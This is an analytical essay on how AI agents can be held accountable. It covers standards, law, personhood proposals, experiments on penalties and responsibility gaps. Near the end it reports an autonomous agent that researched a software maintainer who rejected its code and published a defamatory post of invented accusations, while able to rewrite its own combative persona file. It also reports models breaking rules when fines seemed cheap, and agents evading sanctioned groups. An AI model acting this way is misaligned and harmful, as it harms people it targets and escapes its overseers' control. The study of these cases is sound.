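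Comparing an agent with the best available system takes account of what machines can do. If a rival's agent makes a tenth of the errors, being no worse than a clerk is a poor excuse. But the best system can change every few months. A retailer that bought an excellent agent in January could be at fault by June without having changed anything, and nearly everyone would be at fault nearly all the time. Defenders can reply that courts have always raised standards as better equipment became affordable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for losses in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but by then they were cheap and reliable. The benchmark is more defensible if it means the best system that a careful retailer could reasonably have adopted by the time of the failure,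 allowing some time to test the replacement.

The third benchmark is a document describing how a company intends its models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of the business that deploys the model, and that business's instructions above the user's. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies more on judgment. It suggests that its model Claude consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, which adds an ethical requirement to the competent-human benchmark.

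The obvious objection is that the developer sets the standard by which it is judged. It can make the text vague, or revise it after an embarrassing failure. These documents also give little guidance on particular jobs. Neither specifies whether 30 days run from the order or from delivery, so an agent that followed the retailer's misleading sheet could plausibly claim to have complied with both.

A published specification at least separates two kinds of complaint. If the model did what the specification describes, the complaint is about the specification and the company that wrote it. If the model did something else, the company has failed to meet its own standard and can't easily claim that it intended the behaviour. This distinction is useful, provided that outsiders can test whether models follow the specification and can see which version applied at the time. It supports using a specification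 as a minimum standard, but a developer could meet its own specification and still fall short of what a customer is entitled to.

### Driving tests for machines

Lawmakers have gone furthest with external standards for driving. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers vehicles that drive themselves without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. The government may authorise such a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally. The government must assess safety using a statement of principles, which must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles, which provides the missing standard for their total effect.

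Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", in practice most likely a company, with good finances and a good reputation. This entity has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. In the Act's wording, the vehicle itself "has committed a traffic infraction", and the entity receives the notice. The government can order the entity to take steps against similar infractions, make it compensate other road users, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. It doesn't have to show that the entity was careless to use any of these powers, but it can't issue the notices or fines if a separately licensed operator's failure was the whole cause of the infraction.

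The Act's main provisions on automated vehicles were still not in force in June 2026, when the government published its draft principles for comment. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and the government can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a final statement.

The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets the minimum at careful and competent driving. This is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. The department decided against a higher standard because nobody had a definition or a way to measure it,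 and because waiting would delay the safety benefits. The best-available benchmark has similar problems.

It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions, because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results and collision figures become available only after the cars are on the road. The ten draft principles instead mostly describe conduct, such as anticipating hazards, obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks and responding to instructions from the emergency services.

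California has many driverless taxis, and until recently its police had trouble citing them. In 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn but issued no ticket. According to Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, the police said their citation books had no box for "robot".

Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees an alleged violation by an autonomous vehicle can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the manufacturer to send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit. The notice carries no fine or penalty points. The department investigates and decides what the company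 must fix, and if the company can't fix it, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit, according to The Washington Times (2026).

On 5 November that year, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV used its power over permits to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It is not clear whether the new notices played any part. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones and recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports. To get the ban lifted, the company must show that it has corrected the problem.

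Nobody was hurt at the construction site. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the ban alongside Waymo's claim to have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. However, that figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, and the company had offered freeway rides in California for only a year. The ban may put some passengers at greater risk if they switch to worse drivers. But a human driver who kept entering closed roadworks could not excuse it with a good record elsewhere, and the same software drives every Waymo car. The DMV could reasonably conclude that the fault would recur, since a recall had not fixed it.

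### Fewer faults, all in one language

The accident-prevention charity RoSPA warned the UK government that comparing machines with human drivers in the aggregate could hide important differences. In office work, these may be differences between customers, which are harder to see than a construction zone.

Suppose that clerks commit faults in 2 of every 10,000 refund decisions and the agent in only 1, but all the agent's faults affect customers who write in Portuguese. Suppose also that these customers send 2% of the requests and that the clerks' faults are spread evenly. At 100,000 requests a day, 2,000 are in Portuguese, and the expected number of faults per day is as follows.

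| Who decides | Faults, Portuguese | Faults, all others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.4 | 19.6 | 20 |
| Agent | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent, with clerks for Portuguese | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The agent halves the total number of wrong decisions, but a customer who writes in Portuguese now faces a wrong decision once in 200 requests instead of once in 5,000, which is 25 times the old risk. The multiple depends on the size of the group. If the group sends a share *s* of all requests, its risk under the agent is 1/(2*s*) times its risk under the clerks, so the group is worse off if it sends less than half of all requests.

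The agent easily beats the competent human on results alone, but not on conduct, because a competent clerk who couldn't follow a message would ask a colleague who could. The UK's draft principles for self-driving vehicles would also count against the agent if someone applied them to refunds. They require the vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and the increase here is very large. They don't seem to require that every group gain equally. If the agent had cut the Portuguese rate by a tenth and everyone else's by half, nobody's risk would have increased.

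If the benchmark is the best available system, the verdict depends on what the forum counts as a system. If it compares only agents, and they all share the weakness because they run on the same few models, the retailer passes. That verdict can't be right, because the last row of the table shows a much better arrangement. The retailer could send the 2,000 Portuguese requests to twenty clerks, who handle 100 a day each, and cut the faults from ten a day to two every five days.

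The developer's specification gives the least help. It asks for accurate work and fair treatment, which implies that each of the ten refusals was a failure, but it sets no error rate by which the retailer could decide whether to keep using the agent. The specification would be more useful if it also listed the languages in which the developer had tested the model, because a retailer that used the agent in an unlisted language would then have ignored a known limit.

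Going back to clerks for everyone would wrong twice as many customers, which is a good reason not to do it. But that doesn't justify leaving the agent as it is, because the retailer doesn't have to choose between the first two rows. The retailer may have an excuse for the first few weeks, because an overall fault rate of 1 in 10,000 looks excellent until somebody breaks it down by language. Once it knows, the refusals continue because it has decided not to employ twenty people, and it has to justify that decision to the customers who write in Portuguese.

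## The view that agents should answer for themselves

On both views above, the retailer does all the explaining. The agent leaves a log, and people use it to work out what went wrong and what to change. They often start late, because nobody looks until a customer complains, and the agent has no duty to report that it can barely follow Portuguese. Some researchers therefore want agents to take part in accountability themselves, by keeping the right records, answering questions and changing their plans afterwards. Others want institutions to give agents legal duties and money to compensate their victims.

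### Robots at a hearing

Cranefield and Oren describe agents that can both give an account and demand one. In their example, a fictional earthquake, robots and drones from several countries work under a human operator. A supply robot, S1, is heading for a zone where it would block the way of another robot, C3, which is rescuing casualties. S1 agrees to go round, which should add an hour. On the way it meets an unmapped hazard that a third robot has to deal with, and this delays the supplies by several more hours while the wounded get much worse.

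The operator asks for an account, and S1 provides its planned route. The operator asks why it did not take the direct route, and S1 answers that C3 was in the way. C3 explains that it was on a high-priority rescue. The operator accepts this and asks why S1 did not request a special mapping flight. S1 replies that its rules allow one only if the mission's priority is above 5 and its map is at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old.

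A day-old map may be fine in normal times, but not after an earthquake, so the operator lowers the limit to one hour. The operator also sends a large drone with the urgent supplies and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so they can fly more often. The next day a drone crashes because its battery check didn't account for the cold, and all the drones get a better check. A few days later several mapping drones stop working for lack of maintenance. This time the operator has to explain to a supervisor why nobody consulted a technician.

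The hearing works much as it did for the clerk, whose answers led her manager to a badly written policy sheet. But nobody in the story punishes a robot; the remedies are new rules, better data and an extra delivery. This still counts as accountability for Bovens, because the operator could have withdrawn S1 from service. Kun, who thinks accountability requires a sanction, would have to say that the robots only helped with an investigation.

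### What such an agent would have to do

Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda, not a working system, and most of its items correspond to a stage of the agent's work.

The agent first needs to know what it will have to answer for. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport, the passenger can't reasonably complain about a trip of 25, even if 20 was possible. An accountable agent should likewise plan to meet a threshold, and the forum should ask questions only when the agent falls short. Bad luck should excuse some failures, but not all. A city that builds its storm drains for a flood that comes once in 20 years can appeal to best practice when a once-in-a-century flood overwhelms them. Cranefield and Oren leave open how software could represent best practice, or detect when it has changed.

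While it works, the agent has to decide what to record. Supporters of this view want it to record, at each decision, the relevant facts, the options it considered, its reasons and the results. But nobody knows in advance which facts will be relevant. The refund agent might accurately record the policy sheet and the order date, yet never have opened the web page that promises 30 days from delivery. Recording everything is expensive, and the records would mix one customer's private details with another's.

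After an agent falls short, someone has to decide whether an inquiry is worthwhile. It usually isn't for a taxi that takes 31 minutes instead of 30, unless the passenger missed an expensive flight. If there is an inquiry, the agent can hand over its whole record, which few people could analyse, or a summary. A summary is more useful, but it lets the agent select the evidence against itself, which is a problem even if its explanation is true.

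The debate then needs both "why" and "what if" questions. An agent may give better evidence than a clerk, because the manager can change the sheet to "30 days from delivery", run the case again a few dozen times and see how often the refusal disappears. Finally, the forum has to choose remedies without adding too much procedure. In the earthquake story, every drone got the new battery check, although perhaps only those from warm countries needed it.

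Agents may prove more useful for holding other systems to account than for answering for themselves. Suppose the order database shows the order date in a field labelled "delivered". An agent that noticed parcels apparently arriving on the day of purchase could question the software that runs the database, and refuse to rely on the field until it got a satisfactory answer. No employee has time to do this for 100,000 requests a day.

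Cranefield and Oren also expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. This is true of an agent programmed to minimise penalties, but it is much less obvious that a language model would behave this way.

### A ship, a purse and a register

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) begins with an agent with no traceable owner. Someone sets up an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, and then dies. The agent keeps running for years and eventually causes a loss. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not help the victim, because the sponsor is dead. In other cases, the sponsor may be hiding behind shell companies.

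Leibo and colleagues propose that courts should be able to act against the agent itself. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and reassemble for a purpose. A society could let an agent make contracts and subject it to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owners are out of reach.

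Unlike a ship, however, a seized piece of software might have no buyers, and its owner might have kept a copy. The agent therefore needs an asset. Leibo and colleagues take their model from the Roman *peculium*, a fund that slave owners allowed enslaved people to use in business. The owner was liable for the business's debts only up to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be capital or insurance registered to an agent, from which people harmed by the agent could collect.

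The size of the fund matters. If the refund agent has €50,000 and wrongly refuses refunds on 2,000 coats worth €180 each in a day, the fund runs out after 277 coats, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes. Under Roman law, an owner who had ordered a transaction was liable for all of it, and the modern version would need the same safeguard. Enslaved traders also had a personal reason to protect the fund, since some used it to buy their freedom. An agent has no comparable stake, so a digital fund may pay victims without making the agent any more careful.

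Sanctions need not be financial. Leibo and colleagues cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities looked after shared resources better when they could choose between milder and harsher penalties. For agents, milder penalties could include extra monitoring and probation. Harsher ones would cut off an agent's network access, take its deposit or cancel its registration. Other registered agents would then have to refuse to deal with it or risk sanctions themselves, much as medieval courts put outlaws beyond the protection of the law.

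### The agent that comes back

An agent can escape all of these penalties by copying itself and applying for fresh credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to avoid its debts and reappears under a new name. People find it much harder to start again, because they can't easily replace their bodies and everyone who knows them.

One solution is to tie each agent to a permanent identity. A registrar would check the operator's identity and the agent's code, and take a deposit. An operator whose agent had been penalized could create new ones only on probation, if at all. Leibo and colleagues also describe an alternative in which an agent may operate only if somebody agrees to supervise it. When the agent causes harm, its supervisor loses some standing too, so a new agent that seemed suspicious would struggle to find a supervisor. In both designs, the companies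 behind the base models would help enforce the rules by refusing to serve agents without valid registration.

That last step is weak, because developers have published the weights of many capable models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without permission. An agent running on one of these models could still be shut out of legitimate trade, but that would not hinder an agent that steals instead of selling things.

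Sanctioning an individual agent is also harder when a business routinely runs many copies of it. Leibo and colleagues have in mind a long-running agent with its own memory and history. Withdrawing only the copy of the refund agent that refused the coat refund would achieve nothing, because the other copies share its misreading. The only sensible target for a sanction is the retailer's whole deployment, and the retailer would then bear the loss.

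### Personhood as a shield

The idea of legal personhood for machines became notorious in 2016, when a draft European Parliament report suggested "electronic personhood" for sophisticated robots (Philosophical Disquisitions, *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?*, 2017). In reply, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two law professors, Diamantis and Grant, concluded in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that the difficulty of holding electronic persons accountable outweighed any moral interests their personhood might protect.

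They worry that owners would hide behind the new legal person and leave it with too little money to pay anyone. States have benefited from a similar separation. When the International Tin Council collapsed in 1985 with enormous debts, its creditors tried to recover them from the member governments. The House of Lords held that the Council was a separate legal entity and that its members did not owe the money.

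American legislators have given the same reason for ruling out AI personhood. Cody Maynard, who sponsored a bill in Oklahoma, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies should not be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI" (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). Legislators have other motives too. The sponsor of Idaho's law warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and brothels staffed by robots (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026).

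Idaho's 2022 statute forbids personhood for artificial intelligence, along with animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 statute bars government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts North Dakota as a third such state, but this seems to be a mistake. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition before passing the bill in 2023, and the law only gives a general definition of "person".

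Tennessee's legislature passed SB 837 in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. The bill excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", and AI Law Wiki (2026) listed it as awaiting the governor's signature on 26 April. Bills in Tennessee become law unless the governor vetoes them in time, so it has probably taken effect or will, although The Regulatory Review still called it pending in late June. Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April. The bill appears to have failed, because HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that he hoped to bring back some of his ideas. Ohio's bill, which was still in a House committee in April, goes furthest against a digital peculium. According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes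 comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, it would bar AI systems from owning property or managing bank accounts and make owners or developers responsible for any harm.

Defenders of personhood have a fairly good reply to the charge that it would shield owners. Leibo and colleagues would still pursue the operator whenever one can be found, so the agent would be an additional defendant. They also want the fund for cases where there is no owner to shield. But if the law offered limited liability to agents without owners, some owners would hide their connection to their agents. The reply therefore works only if registration is compulsory and an operator who is found later has to pay whatever the fund did not cover.

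A ban on AI personhood would not remove the liability shield either. Liebman points out that these statutes leave corporations as legal persons, and cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies run by AI. Someone who wants an agent to have few assets and limited liability can already put it in charge of a small company.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the law might treat an agent first as an artifact, then as a minor, and only much later as a responsible individual. For now, Burgess gives the owner ultimate responsibility.

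The customer with the refused coat does not need the agent to be a legal person. A law could require the retailer to keep a deposit for people its agent harms, and hold the retailer liable for any damages beyond that amount. The deposit would belong to the retailer, so even Ohio's bill would presumably allow it. Personhood adds something only when the owner is missing, and even then a court may not need it, since American courts already hear forfeiture cases against sums of cash, which are not legal persons.

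### Can a penalty deter an agent?

A fund can pay victims even if the agent does not care about losing the money. Whether sanctions also improve the agent's conduct depends on how they are meant to work.

Deterrence requires the agent to behave differently because it expects a penalty. The other measures work without that expectation. Retraining changes the model itself, removing permissions limits the damage an agent can do even if it keeps misreading dates, and withdrawal from service stops all its work, including its mistakes. Kun regards reward and punishment as tools for improving future behaviour, and on that view a forum should use whichever works. But retraining, restrictions and withdrawal would also work on a machine that didn't understand why they were imposed, so deterrence is the case to examine if agents are to answer for themselves as a clerk does.

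Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how twelve language models respond to the prospect of a fine. Each model played a purchasing assistant at a fictional company, choosing a supplier of toner cartridges. Its instructions told it to watch costs but also included a state rule that suppliers must have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. In some versions, the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, so even a certain fine would only have cancelled out the saving. The researchers ran each version 25 times per model and counted how often the model chose a certified supplier.

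| Model | Rule alone | Rule with small fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| The five others | 100% | 100% |

The small fine made some models much less obedient, as if it were a price for breaking the rule. Economists saw the same pattern in a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after a fine was introduced. Gemini returned to 100% compliance when the audit became likely and the fine rose to $7,200. Okamoto and colleagues write that information about penalties lowered compliance in all their models, but five did not change in this comparison. The drops of a few points could easily be due to chance, because the uncertainty around a single figure spans about 20 points.

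News that a peer company had been fined also had a large effect. With a more neutrally worded rule and weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time. When the instructions mentioned the fine, it did so 92% of the time. Gemini's rate rose from 12% to 80%.

These models clearly respond to information about penalties, but the company would have paid the fine and the agent would have lost nothing. The experiment shows how a model weighs its employer's costs against a rule, which is useful to know before letting it make purchases. It doesn't show a model trying to avoid a penalty of its own.

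### Games with punishment

Other experiments do let agents punish each other. Most use the public goods game, in which each player gets some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, so the group does best when everyone contributes, but each player gains by holding back. When people can pay to punish those who hold back, contributions usually rise.

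Punishment mostly fails to make language models more cooperative. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. The agents also hardly retaliated. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. The more a model's agents punished, the further their contributions fell, with a correlation of −0.84. The correlation alone doesn't show which came first, since falling contributions also give agents more to punish.

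*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave each agent 20 tokens per round and let it choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Members of the group with sanctions got extra tokens, which they could spend to reward or punish other members at one token per unit. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), agents based on GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions and cooperated, while agents based on models trained to reason at length chose the group without sanctions and exploited it. The reasoning models may have responded to the threat of punishment by choosing the group where nobody could punish them. An agent that returns under a new name avoids punishment in a similar way.

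A penalty can also work without deterring anyone. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models act as merchants who can lie about their goods, and complaints damage their reputation. Some honest sales also draw complaints, so the rule allows a small excess. Suppose a lie draws a complaint with probability *p*, an honest sale draws one with probability *q*, and the rule allows a complaint rate of up to *q*(1 + *m*). A merchant can then lie in a share of sales up to *mq*/(*p* − *q*) and stay within the limit. If *q* is 5% and *m* is one half, that share is about 3% when buyers complain about 80% of lies and 10% when they complain about 30%.

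When the researchers told a model to exploit this tolerance, it lied far too much, with a fabrication level of 0.47 to 0.77. Its reputation crashed, and the rule limited the harm to buyers, though the harm stayed well above what a perfectly calculating agent would have caused. So the penalty was of some use against an agent that had failed to adjust to it.

*Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated crime rates fell to zero once its agents read that serious consequences were likely. Those agents were playing human characters in an imaginary country, so the result is weak evidence that punishment would deter AI agents themselves. It shows that a model predicts people will fear prison, which it could have learned from crime novels.

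These experiments don't show whether agents can care about a penalty for its own sake. The tokens have no value outside the game, and a model may just be continuing a familiar kind of story about games. The punishments reach the agents only as text and don't change the underlying model. A larger model, or one whose training had attached real consequences to its record, might behave quite differently. For now, a retailer would be unwise to rely on the threat of a fine to keep its refund agent careful, and with some models the threat could make things worse.

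### Accountability or repair

Suppose the manager decides that the agent should have checked the delivery date, an engineer adds a line to its instructions, and the wrong refusals stop. The customers are better off, but the agent has only been repaired. The case would be different if the agent's answers had affected the judgment and the judgment had then affected its conduct in ways the added line could not.

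This is easier to test with agents than with people, because agents can be copied. The retailer could make three groups of copies from one agent with a lasting memory. The first group would receive only the corrected rule. The second would also have a hearing, in which the manager questioned the agent, checked its answers against the records and explained the decision. The third would receive the same rule and hearing, and would also lose permissions for each further fault. All three groups would then handle requests that the correction had not mentioned, such as warranty claims with an unclear start date.

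If the groups did equally well, the hearing and the penalty would have had no effect beyond that of the new rule. If the copies that had been through a hearing asked about the ambiguous dates before refusing a claim, while the others guessed, that would be evidence that answering for the mistake had changed them. There would be evidence of deterrence only if the group facing penalties took still more care, including in cases where it had no reason to expect a check. The retailer would also have to repeat the test with a penalty that fell only on the agent, since the agent might otherwise just be protecting its employer.

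Even a clear success would apply only to copies that remembered the hearing. A fresh copy with the old instructions would probably refuse the next coat, so the manager would still need the engineer.

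## The view that sometimes nobody can answer

Suppose the retailer had done everything right. It had written a clear policy sheet, tested the agent on thousands of old cases and given its reviewers enough time, and the agent still refused the coat for a reason nobody could have foreseen. The customer should get her €180, but it is hard to say who deserves blame. Some philosophers think nobody does, and that such cases will become more common as machines do more by themselves.

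### The lift and the robot bomber

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses a candle to illustrate the usual rule that people are responsible for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. If someone burns down their house with a candle that worked normally, they are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner had no reason to expect an explosion.

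Matthias then imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory. The lift also learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works, and an investigator may find no mistake by a programmer. He thinks society can't do without such machines and will have to find some way to deal with the responsibility gap.

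*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) considers a more serious case, in which a robot aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The robot acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned the army about this risk, or if the robot has learned things they could not predict. Nor is the officer who sent the robot responsible, on his view, because the officer did not choose its target. He also argues that nobody can punish the robot, because punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move people to sympathy or remorse.

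Sparrow compares such robots to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them but are too young to bear the blame themselves. Unlike Matthias, he concludes that armies should not use these weapons at all, because a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death.

### Testing the premises

Together, the two articles yield an argument with four premises.

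1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody who builds or uses a learning machine can foresee or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. There is no other candidate.

If all four are true, nobody is responsible for the harm.

The first premise depends on how precisely a person has to foresee the harm. A driver who races through a town can't know whom she will hit, but she is to blame if she hits someone. Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can predict errors statistically, and rejects it because a good average doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. That is true, but a retailer that knows its agent gets one decision in a thousand wrong has still chosen to accept that rate. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says the lift's maker might be responsible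 for selling it without a proper warning, though there may have been no safer system to sell. The retailer in the refund case did have a safer system, because it used to employ clerks.

Matthias mainly had in mind machines that keep learning while they work, so the second premise is weaker for many of today's agents. The language model inside an agent usually stays fixed between updates, so the retailer can test the same model that will later handle its customers. Tests won't reveal everything, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions is much closer to Matthias's lift. But the deployer also decides what the agent may do without asking, and a lack of control is a poor excuse for someone who chose it. Sparrow expects combat to become too fast for human approval, so that any country that insists on it will lose. A retailer isn't under that pressure and can take a day to have a person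 approve a refund.

The third premise is plausible if responsibility means deserving punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this part of Sparrow's case the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Someone who regards sanctions as a way to correct behaviour could reject Sparrow's requirement that punishment involve suffering, because people can restrict or retrain a machine. Sparrow could accept this and still say that the dead soldiers' relatives are owed more than changes to the machine.

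The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because Sparrow's list leaves out the army as an organisation. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility for what such weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance as a condition of holding a prestigious office. An officer who agreed to this could hardly object that she hadn't expected to be held responsible. But if she had no say over whether the robot was used, she would be a scapegoat, much like the people in Elish's moral crumple zones. The proposal is more convincing if the office includes the power to refuse to use the robot.

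A narrower claim still holds, which is that sometimes nobody deserves blame for a particular outcome. Matthias describes a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. The responsibility gap looks larger in his article partly because he mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability as one thing, when a company can owe compensation for an accident without deserving blame for it.

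### One gap, four gaps or none

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that any such gap exists. He thinks the argument for one relies on too narrow a picture of how people hold one another responsible. In everyday life they do so in several ways, such as asking for reasons, criticising someone's character or demanding amends, depending on the case. Even if nobody deserves punishment for refusing the coat, the customer can ask the retailer for an explanation and insist that it change the system.

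This is a good reply in the retailer's case, but it seems too hasty as a general claim. A widow whose husband died in the bombing in Sparrow's example might get an explanation and a pension and still reasonably feel that something was missing. Tigard's flexible practices also need somebody to apply them to, and some agents have no visible owner.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci reject both the view that the responsibility gap is insoluble and the view that it is a false problem. They argue that there are at least four gaps with different causes, some of them organisational or legal, and that software that never learns can produce them too. Their division applies to agents roughly as follows.

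| Gap | What is missing | Example | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | A well-tested agent refuses a valid return for an unforeseeable reason | Compensation without proof of fault |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to those affected | Shop staff can't tell a customer why the agent refused | Decisions that staff can understand and question |
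| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to citizens | A benefits office can't justify an agent's rejection of a claim | Disclosure duties that override a vendor's secrecy |
| Active responsibility | People able and willing to prevent harm | Engineers don't know that testing other languages is their job | Clear duties, training and time |

Matthias and Sparrow describe only the first of these gaps. An organisation can do a lot about the other three without settling whether machines make real choices. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole system of people and machines for "meaningful human control". The system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved should understand both what it can do and their responsibility for it. This is sensible advice, but it only helps when people want to be accountable.

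### Unaccountable by construction

Nguyen and colleagues claim more broadly that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They think earlier work, including Nissenbaum's account of the four barriers, too often treats every failure as an obstacle that better standards or audits could remove.

Nguyen and colleagues start from the idea that being accountable is a status, like being a company director. A director's status exists only because an institution's rules confer it on people whom the institution expects to perform the role, and knowing a lot about business is not enough to acquire it. Likewise, somebody can be accountable for an agent only if the arrangement includes an actor who can perform the role of answering to a forum. Without such an actor, the forum has nobody to call. They call this "constitutive unaccountability",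 because the arrangement lacks something that accountability consists of, rather than just making accountability harder.

To find out which conditions leave nobody able to answer, the researchers searched a database of academic papers in March 2026, got 472 results and, after screening these and following up citations, chose 15 papers. They then went back to 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had conducted for a wider project on accountability. Thirteen interviewees did technical work, seven were legal specialists, and seven studied or managed the social side of AI. The researchers derived 20 conditions from the papers and interviews. In one, agents create further agents, so the chain of parties involved keeps growing. In another, which came up only in the interviews, the people who build a system have never heard of the standards that apply to it.

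They turned each condition into a question, such as whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for bad outcomes. A "no" counts as a sign of unaccountability. They then asked all 20 questions about OpenClaw, free open-source software that lets anyone run a personal agent on their own computer. They relied on its documentation, a security analysis, and the account of a man whom an OpenClaw agent had attacked.

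### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python programming library for drawing charts that gets about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the software. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change that was supposed to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that rejecting it was routine, because the project requires a human who understands any new code.

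The agent behind the account then researched Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". The post presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

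Nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deployed such an agent was responsible in theory, but that finding the computer it ran on was impossible in practice. He asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked.

The owner did so after six days (Nguyen and colleagues say "over a week") but chose to remain anonymous. Shambaugh had not named them on his blog by the end of July. In his follow-up post, he says he found a few clues to the owner's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt.

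The operator described the agent as a "social experiment". They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. They switched it between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything it did. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published. When the complaints arrived, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running.

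The agent's personality came from a text file called SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

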